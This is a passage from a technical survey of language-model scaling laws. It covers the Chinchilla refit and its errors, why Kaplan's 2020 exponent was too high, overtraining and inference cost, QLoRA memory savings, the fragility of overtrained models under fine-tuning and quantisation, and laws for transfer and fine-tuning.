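Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Tokens grow as C^(α/(α+β)), so parameters and tokens grow at the same rate only if α and β are equal, which would make both exponents 0.50. The fitted α was larger than β, so this method favoured smaller models than the other two did. For Gopher's budget, it gives 40 billion parameters.

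### Errors in the fit

Most of this difference came from a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data for 245 of the runs from the position and colour of the points in one of the original paper's charts, and refitted the formula. They excluded five runs that used very little data for the size of their models, which the formula fits badly.

| | Original fit | Refit |
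|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Parameters grow as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 59 | 18 |

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that they had averaged the fitting error over the runs when they should have summed it, which made the fitting program stop before it found the best constants. The same problem explains why their paper reported an implausibly narrow range for the parameter exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

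Rounding also made the published constants less accurate. Using 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849 raises the predicted data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Rounding both exponents to two decimal places moves the best model size for Gopher's compute budget from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion, and the ratio from 59 tokens per parameter to 93.

The review *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) discusses the difficulty of fitting such laws and illustrates it with a toy simulation. One reason for the difficulty is that, for a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the best model size. By the refitted formula, a model half or twice the best size for Gopher's budget has a loss only 0.005 higher, although its ratio of tokens to parameters is 74 or 5 instead of 18. Small errors in the measured losses can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way. Even the refit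 is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. Missing the optimum slightly does little harm, however. Training a model half or twice the best size wastes the equivalent of about 18% of the compute.

The main result still holds, because the other two methods did not use the formula and the refit now agrees with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the key results hold even with sizeable errors in the parameter counts. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that model size and training data should grow equally. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found that a higher ratio was best.

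The refit also raises E, the estimate of how low the loss can go, from 1.69 to 1.82. The original value was close to the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues had suggested as a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but the two teams used different text and vocabularies, so the numbers were not directly comparable.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. The next table gives the formula's predictions for both models, calculated from the unrounded constants and rounded separately.

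| | Gopher, original fit | Chinchilla, original fit | Gopher, refit | Chinchilla, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.221 | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher's shortage of data raised its loss far more than its limited size did. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by about 0.03 nats, while its additional training data lowers it by 0.06 to 0.08 nats. The predicted net improvement in loss is only 2.4% under the original fit and 1.3% under the refit. Chinchilla also used about 17% more compute than Gopher by the 6ND rule, which accounts for only about 0.005 nats of the difference.

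The improvement on benchmarks was much easier to see.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Natural Questions, trivia | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |
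| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Its average score also beat the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. The gains were smallest on the common-sense tests. Hoffmann and colleagues also generated 25,000 unprompted samples from each model and found that the average toxicity scores were almost the same.

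The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, a slightly different vocabulary and a different mix of the same text sources. It was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of pure text prediction. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate sizes. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, in which case even their own estimates of the best size for very large compute budgets would be too high.

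### Why the 2020 estimate was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had planned their runs for about 130 billion tokens and used losses from earlier points in those runs to judge shorter training. At those points the learning rate had barely started to fall. A run planned to end there would have lowered its learning rate by then and reached a lower loss, so the 2020 data made short training look worse than it was.

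Both teams found that compute-optimal training stops before convergence, so stopping early cannot in itself be the mistake. But versions of that explanation are still common. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the bias to the use of early results from runs that had not converged.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Pearce and Song, attributes much of the gap to the embedding tables, which the 2020 paper left out of its parameter count. Pearce and Song approximate a model's total parameters as N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. By this formula, embeddings make up 99.8% of the parameters in the smallest 2020 model, half in a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters, and under 4% in the largest 2020 model.

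A simplified example shows why this raises the exponent. Suppose that with 100 times the compute, the best model is 10 times as large, so the true exponent is 0.50. If the count misses 90% of the small model's parameters but none of the large model's, the model appears to grow 100-fold. Compute, which is proportional to the parameter count, appears to grow 1,000-fold. The estimated exponent is then 2/3.

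Pearce and Song simulated the 2020 study by using the Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Matching the learning-rate schedule to several run lengths moved the exponent only slightly, and in the opposite direction from the one Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted.

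Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result at about its original scale, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the suspected problems one after another. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

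| Training and counting method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate falling over each run's planned length as well | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

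The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the 2020 models it probably shared its parameters with the embedding table, which would explain why the count left it out. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no arithmetic, but computing the scores takes a full matrix multiplication. Omitting this multiplication understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Pearce and Song had identified largely the same omission, so two independent teams support this explanation.

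In the 2020 paper, the learning rate rose over the first 3,000 steps of training, a warmup that took about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. For small models, the best training run would have ended before the warmup did. The extra tokens they needed to finish it made the best model at low compute look too small, so the best size appeared to grow with compute faster than it really does. Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup to one token per parameter.

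The remaining difference came from using the same optimiser settings for every model size. With a batch of 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so they helped only after Porian and colleagues also made Adam average the squared gradient over more steps.

With these corrections, extrapolating from runs of at most 2.6×10^19 FLOP to Chinchilla's budget, which is over 20,000 times as large, gave a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. The learning rate never fell in these runs, so the Chinchilla result does not require a matched schedule. A falling rate does lower the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues said, but it has little effect on the best split between model size and data. Porian and colleagues tuned the settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour that ratio, but their further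 analysis suggested that the effect was small.

The uncounted layer and the long warmup are enough to explain the published exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept both problems but used well-tuned optimiser settings. Tuning explains why the uncorrected figure was as high as 0.88, and Kaplan and colleagues' batch-size correction had already removed most of that effect.

More recent experiments suggest that tuning matters more than how parameters are counted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. No law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. These results contradict the earlier explanation less than they seem to, because Lourie and colleagues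 mainly tested how well a law predicts the loss of larger models, while the dispute was over the best split of compute between model size and data. The 2020 experiments also included models thousands of times smaller than the smallest in the 2026 study.

### Was it a bug?

In mid-2026, a widely shared Chinese article claimed that a bug in OpenAI's 2020 paper had sent the industry in the wrong direction for two years. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a blog post written in reply, attributes the word "bug" to Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI. Almeida admitted missing the problem too, and asked only for a corrective note on the paper.

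Kaplan and colleagues chose the embedding count and the warmup deliberately and reported both openly, so neither was a bug in the sense of a program doing something unintended. The missing arithmetic of the last layer was a plain accounting error rather than a programming one. The fitting program that stopped early in the Chinchilla paper was closer to a bug.

The blog post goes too far in the other direction when it argues that any team working under the conditions of 2020 would have got the same biased curve. Porian and colleagues point out that the problem is visible in one of the 2020 paper's own charts, where the best number of steps for many budgets is close to or below the 3,000 warmup steps. Still, the poor settings made the loss of small models look too high and the missing layer made their compute look too low, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the curve of loss against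 compute and were hard to notice there.

The error wasted compute. By the refitted formula, the best split between model size and training data would have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of the compute, Gopher's with half and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third. These are rough estimates, since the models used different text. The 2020 formula doesn't fully explain the waste, because following it would have produced even larger models for the same compute budgets.

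### The effect on fine-tuning

Under the Chinchilla correction, every cost that depends on model size grows more slowly with pretraining compute. When pretraining compute increases by a factor of 1,000, the cost of fine-tuning the compute-optimal model on a given dataset rises by a factor of about 32 under the Chinchilla result, compared with about 155 under the 2020 result.

Chinchilla needs a quarter of the memory Gopher does. By the 16-byte rule, full fine-tuning takes 14 GPUs with 80 GB each instead of 56. Storage for each tuned copy and arithmetic per token also fall to a quarter. Hoffmann and colleagues presented this as a benefit separate from the better scores, since users need these resources repeatedly, while the developer pretrains the model only once. Developers later trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them smaller still.

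The best model for GPT-3's compute budget would have 51 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning would take 11 such GPUs, compared with 35 for GPT-3, but a typical server has only eight.

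## Smaller models trained on more text, and fine-tuning on one GPU, 2023 to 2025

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't minimize the total compute used over a model's lifetime. Running a model with N parameters takes 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, and users of a popular model can send it billions of tokens a day. A developer can instead train a smaller model on more text until it reaches the same loss, which reduces the compute needed for every token afterwards. Researchers call this overtraining because it goes past the compute-optimal point, but the base model normally keeps improving.

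### Counting the cost of running a model

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute, counting both training and use:

minimise 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = target loss

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use, including prompts, and L is the additive formula from the Chinchilla paper.

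In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. A 7-billion-parameter model could replace it. By the refitted formula, the smaller model's parameter penalty is 0.035 nats higher, so its data penalty must be lower by the same amount, 0.104 instead of 0.139. That takes 577 billion training tokens instead of 260 billion. The table gives the result for both sets of constants, with compute in units of 10^22 FLOP.

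| | 13 billion, original fit | 7 billion, original fit | 13 billion, refit | 7 billion, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 619 billion | 1,333 billion | 260 billion | 577 billion |
| Training compute | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Compute in use | 5.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

The smaller model saves 16% under the original constants, close to the 17% that Sardana and colleagues report, and 28% under the refit. The saving depends on how much people use the model. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model over only 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is barely different, with 6 billion parameters and 18% more training data. To match a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, which saves 28%.

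Counting operations understates the advantage of small models. Training typically uses 40% to 60% of a chip's peak speed, but generating text can use as little as 1%, because the model produces tokens one at a time and the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. When Sardana and colleagues accounted for this difference, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens cost 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, though it needed only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative.

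The calculation requires the developer to predict demand before training starts. It also assumes that demand does not depend on model size, though a faster model may well attract more users. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to running costs, since some architectures are slower than others of the same size. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, mention a 2025 study that adds the delay from running the model to the scaling analysis.

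### Whether the laws hold for very long training

Nearly all the Chinchilla runs used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so the advice to use many more relied on extrapolation. To test that extrapolation, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating text. The smallest models were trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. The loss kept falling in every case, and average scores on a large set of benchmarks rose as it fell.

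Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at up to about 640 tokens per parameter. They used small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, with 300 times less compute than it took to train that model. They could also predict average benchmark error from the loss.

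Both teams found that models trained at different fixed ratios improve with compute at nearly the same rate. The additive formula explains why. Suppose its two exponents are equal and every model gets M tokens per parameter, so that D = M × N. Substituting this into C = 6 × N × D gives:

L − E = 6^(α/2) × (A × M^(α/2) + B × M^(−α/2)) × C^(−α/2)

M appears only inside the bracket, so a different ratio raises or lowers the line of reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. In the Chinchilla refit, the two exponents are close enough for this to be a good approximation.

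The exact benefit of very long training is harder to predict. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got an irreducible loss of 0.17 nats, which is implausibly low for natural text. With all the runs included, the estimate rose to 1.45. Too low an estimate exaggerates the benefit of additional text, and they concluded that laws fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of long training. None of their curves fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Their own cost calculations use the Chinchilla constants, so the savings they calculate at extreme ratios are probably somewhat too large.

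They also looked for a critical size, below which no amount of text would let a model catch up with a compute-optimal one. They saw no plateau and so found no evidence of a critical size, but a loss curve can keep falling for a very long time while approaching a floor that is still too high. The formula they used does imply a critical size, because a model's loss can never fall below E + A/N^α. In the example above, the refit puts that size at about 1.9 billion parameters.

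### From LLaMA to thousands of tokens per parameter

Meta made overtraining standard practice. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLaMA* that the best model at a given level of quality is the fastest to run, even if another would be cheaper to train. They trained their 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, and the larger of the two beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters.

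Later developers went much further. In the next table, the token counts for SmolLM3 and the smaller version of Apertus come from *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
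| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| Apertus 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion active, 400 billion in all | 17 trillion | 1,300 active, 43 in all |

Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2×10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and need only 1.3×10^23 FLOP. Meta therefore used more than five times the compute to make the model a quarter of the size, which reduces the compute needed by anyone who runs it. The formula is far outside its tested range here and probably overestimates the small model's performance, so the equivalent model is likely to have fewer than 34 billion parameters. The compute saved by running the smaller model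 would equal the extra training compute once people had run about 11 trillion tokens through it.

Anyone who fine-tunes the model saves from the start, because they don't pay for the extra training. Under the 16-byte rule, full fine-tuning takes 128 GB of memory instead of 540 GB, or two 80 GB GPUs instead of seven. The arithmetic on a given dataset also falls by a factor of four. These savings were a by-product of developers' efforts to reduce the cost of running their models.

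Mixture-of-experts models take little arithmetic to run for their size, but someone who fine-tunes one still has to store all its parameters, which number 400 billion in Trinity Large.

### QLoRA and the 48 GB GPU

The change came from both smaller models and a method for fitting larger ones into less memory. With LoRA, the frozen parameters took up the most memory, at 2 bytes each. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored each of them in 4 bits, or half a byte.

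Quantisation means storing numbers at lower precision. QLoRA stores each parameter in four bits, which can distinguish only 16 values. It splits the parameters into blocks of 64 and records the largest absolute value in each block as a scaling constant. It then divides each parameter by its block's constant and stores the nearest of 16 levels between −1 and 1. Trained parameters follow roughly a bell curve, so the levels are closer together near zero, where most of the parameters are. To compute with a layer, the software expands its parameters to 16 bits, then discards the expanded copy. The LoRA matrices stay at higher precision.

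The scaling constants also take up 32 bits for every 64 parameters. That is half a bit per parameter, or 4 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model. QLoRA quantises the constants too, which reduces this to about 1 GB.

The following table compares the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, excluding activations. Where LoRA is used, matrices of rank 64 are added to all the large matrices in every layer, as Dettmers and colleagues did. These add about 800 million trainable parameters, which take 16 bytes each.

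| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 130 GB | 130 GB | 33.5 GB |
| Their gradients and optimiser data | 910 GB | none | none |
| LoRA matrices, gradients and optimiser data | none | 12.8 GB | 12.8 GB |
| Total | 1,040 GB | 143 GB | 46 GB |

That just fits on one 48 GB GPU. Recomputing activations keeps their share small, and when a long passage makes memory use spike, the software temporarily moves optimiser data to the computer's ordinary memory, much as ZeRO-Offload did. Dettmers and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning needs over 780 GB, which corresponds to 12 bytes per parameter instead of 16. QLoRA reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic, and fine-tuning their best model on one GPU took 24 hours.

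Dettmers and colleagues found that rounding the parameters to 16 levels caused almost no loss of accuracy after fine-tuning. Averaged over LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 53.1% on the MMLU exam questions, against 53.0% for LoRA with 16-bit storage. They did not compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters because it was too expensive, so the claim that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning is untested at the sizes where it would save the most.

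The QLoRA paper's claim about chatbots attracted more attention. Guanaco, a LLaMA model fine-tuned with QLoRA on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers warned that such benchmarks were not reliable. In their own results, the dataset that made the best chatbot did not give the best MMLU scores.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued against such comparisons in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which appeared two days after *QLoRA*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other skills that the training examples did not cover, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The models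 had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. Using a better base model helped far more than adding examples.

This criticism applies to Guanaco's 99.3% because a judge comparing two fluent answers can easily reward style, even though the criticism was not a response to QLoRA and Guanaco learned from people rather than from ChatGPT. It also fits the earlier finding by Hu and colleagues that LoRA mostly strengthens what is already in the model. If so, a group with one GPU depends heavily on how well someone else has pretrained the model, and should benefit from long pretraining.

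### Harm from overtraining

*EvoLM* (2025) points out that Gadre and colleagues' reassuring results mostly concern base models before any fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested models after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each copy.

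The base model improved throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. When the copies were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, those with longer pretraining were better at the new skill but lost more of some older abilities. Springer and colleagues call this harm from longer pretraining "catastrophic overtraining".

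They did not find the problem in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the problem in the 1-billion-parameter model began at around 2,500. If it begins at the same ratio in larger models, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens, fewer than Qwen3-8B was trained on.

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its parameters as pretraining continues. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the trained parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in training, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the model with noise added improves too. Later, sensitivity grows faster than the base model improves,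 and the model with noise added gets worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and in some tasks the damage remained even after they tuned the rate.

They proved that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which raises the error in proportion to σ. Learning strong features therefore reduces the error overall, but once σ falls below a threshold set by the noise, each new feature increases it.

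Quantisation also disturbs the parameters, and Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had already found a similar pattern there. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, then stored the finished models at lower precision. The additional loss followed this formula:

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_P)

P is the number of bits per parameter, and C_T and the γs are fitted constants. The exponents on D and N are similar, so the damage grows roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Beyond some amount of text, further pretraining makes the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding it does more harm.

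If this held for large models, it would be a problem for anyone running an overtrained model in 4 bits. It might matter less for QLoRA, because the LoRA matrices can correct some of the rounding error during fine-tuning.

### Too much text, or a falling learning rate?

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Springer and colleagues acknowledged that the OLMo-1B copies therefore differed in learning rate as well as the amount of text. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning rate accounts for most of the damage from quantisation. They measured this damage in hundreds of saved copies of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, the damage rose early, stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when the rate fell.

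They then repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two schedules. When the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, the damage grew with the amount of text, as before. When the rate stayed constant until a final drop, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. This is good evidence that overtrained models need not become fragile, though the smaller model's result suggests that the amount of text still has some effect.

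Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern for fine-tuning. Later copies of a model lost more of their general abilities, and in SmolLM3 the loss increased suddenly just as the learning rate began to fall. Their explanation is based on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as:

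increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

A high learning rate keeps a model out of narrow valleys in the loss because the steps are too large to stay inside them. When the rate falls, the model can settle into one, which lowers its loss but makes the same fine-tuning step do more harm. Rofin and colleagues say their evidence for this is partly correlational, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

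The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-scale experiments, every run ended with a learning rate of zero, and the longer runs were still more fragile. Watts and colleagues, who include Springer, found the same in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. But the learning rate in these experiments fell gradually over the whole run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, and the experiments do not fully separate the effect of those steps from the effect of longer training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides separate evidence that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable under fine-tuning, but it uses copies of the model from a single pretraining run, so it has the same problem.

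Changing the training method reduces the harm, whatever its exact cause. After a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model had been trained on 4 trillion tokens in the ordinary way, Watts and colleagues used an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss for the last 50 billion. The model lost 31% less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, and 40% less when they stored it in 4 bits. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, never lowered the learning rate during pre-training. Their base models had a loss 0.05 to 0.13 nats higher, but after fine-tuning they beat the best conventionally trained models by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 8 billion, and 0.7 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The gains are small, which suggests that the harm avoided is also small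 when the learning rate for fine-tuning is well chosen.

Only the developer can make these changes, and the usual practice of tuning pretraining for the lowest loss works against them. Yano and colleagues therefore recommend that developers release models trained without the final decay. A group that has only the finished model can still use the lowest learning rate that is enough for the task, as Rofin and colleagues advise. It can also mix some ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data or shift gradually from pretraining text to fine-tuning data. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), both mixing and gradual shifting reduced the damage in overtrained models while keeping most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

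## Scaling laws for fine-tuning itself, 2021 to 2026

A group that fine-tunes on a fixed budget can spend it on a larger base model, on more fine-tuning data or on training more of the model's parameters. The pretraining laws do not show which option is best, because a pretrained model has already learned much of what the new task requires. Since 2021 researchers have fitted separate laws to fine-tuning. Most of these laws suggest choosing the larger model, although they are based on a handful of tasks.

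### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the value of pretraining in units of data. They trained transformers to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on English text. A pretrained model that sees a little Python reaches a certain loss. A model of the same size trained from scratch needs more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law:

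D_T = 1.9×10^4 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings. The table gives D_T for two model sizes, with its ratio to D_F in brackets.

| Python for fine-tuning | 40 million parameters | 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million (475×) | 342 million (1,140×) |
| 3 million characters | 215 million (72×) | 517 million (172×) |
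| 30 million characters | 326 million (11×) | 782 million (26×) |

The formula is only a rough guide to any single case. For the top left cell, it gives a ratio of 475, but Hernandez and colleagues measured about 1,000.

Ten times the fine-tuning data raises D_T by a factor of 1.5, while a model ten times as large raises it by a factor of 2.4. Matching the larger model's gain with data alone takes about 130 times as much Python (the paper rounds this to 100). This equivalence holds only while D_T is much larger than D_F, because new Python data also adds directly to the total effective data. Within that range, a larger base model helps even a group that cannot collect more data. On a small dataset, pretrained models kept improving as they grew, while models trained from scratch stopped improving.

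Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. The exponent on N stayed at 0.38, while the exponent on D_F fell from 0.18 to 0.096. They suggest that the exponent on N depends on the architecture and the target data, and that the exponent on D_F measures how close the pretraining data is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. The evidence for such a general claim is thin because it comes from two pretraining mixtures and one target language.

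Ordinary web text contains some Python, so what looked like transfer from text to Python could have come from Python already in the pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if 0.3% of their text had been Python. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added 0.3% Python to the pretraining text. The effective data would have doubled if hidden Python had explained the result, but it rose 4.5-fold, so most of the effect was real transfer.

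More speculatively, "Scaling Laws for Transfer" extended its formula to a model the size of GPT-3 fine-tuned on a single character of Python. By this estimate, pretraining is equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python. With 300 characters of examples instead of one, the estimate is 2.8 times as large. The paper offered this as a possible reason why large models learn from a few examples in a prompt, although the calculation treats text in a prompt as if the model had trained on it.

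The formula omits the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the number of pretraining steps and a "transfer gap" for each pair of datasets, which determines how efficient fine-tuning would be after unlimited pretraining. The kind of pretraining may also change how a fine-tuning budget should be split between data and model size. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, 2026) found that, in particle physics, well-matched pretraining shifted the best split towards more data and smaller models.

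### Ossification

Pretraining can hurt performance when fine-tuning data is plentiful. Models with 1 million parameters trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters of Python beat pretrained models fine-tuned on the same data. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, suggesting that pretraining sets the parameters in a way that later training cannot easily change. They estimated how much Python a model of each size would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, small pretrained models did not match those trained from scratch.

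Better training settings might prevent ossification. Hernandez and colleagues used learning rates from training on English from scratch and did not try adjusting them to overcome the poor starting point. They also thought large models might behave differently. Springer and colleagues later reported a different problem, harm from overtraining, which appears even when the fine-tuning set is small. Few groups have enough data for ossification to matter, but one with billions of tokens in its own field should at least compare fine-tuning with training from scratch.

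### Model size, pretraining data and trainable parameters

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared the options more directly. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters at Google and fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese and to summarise news in several languages. Their law multiplies the effects:

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

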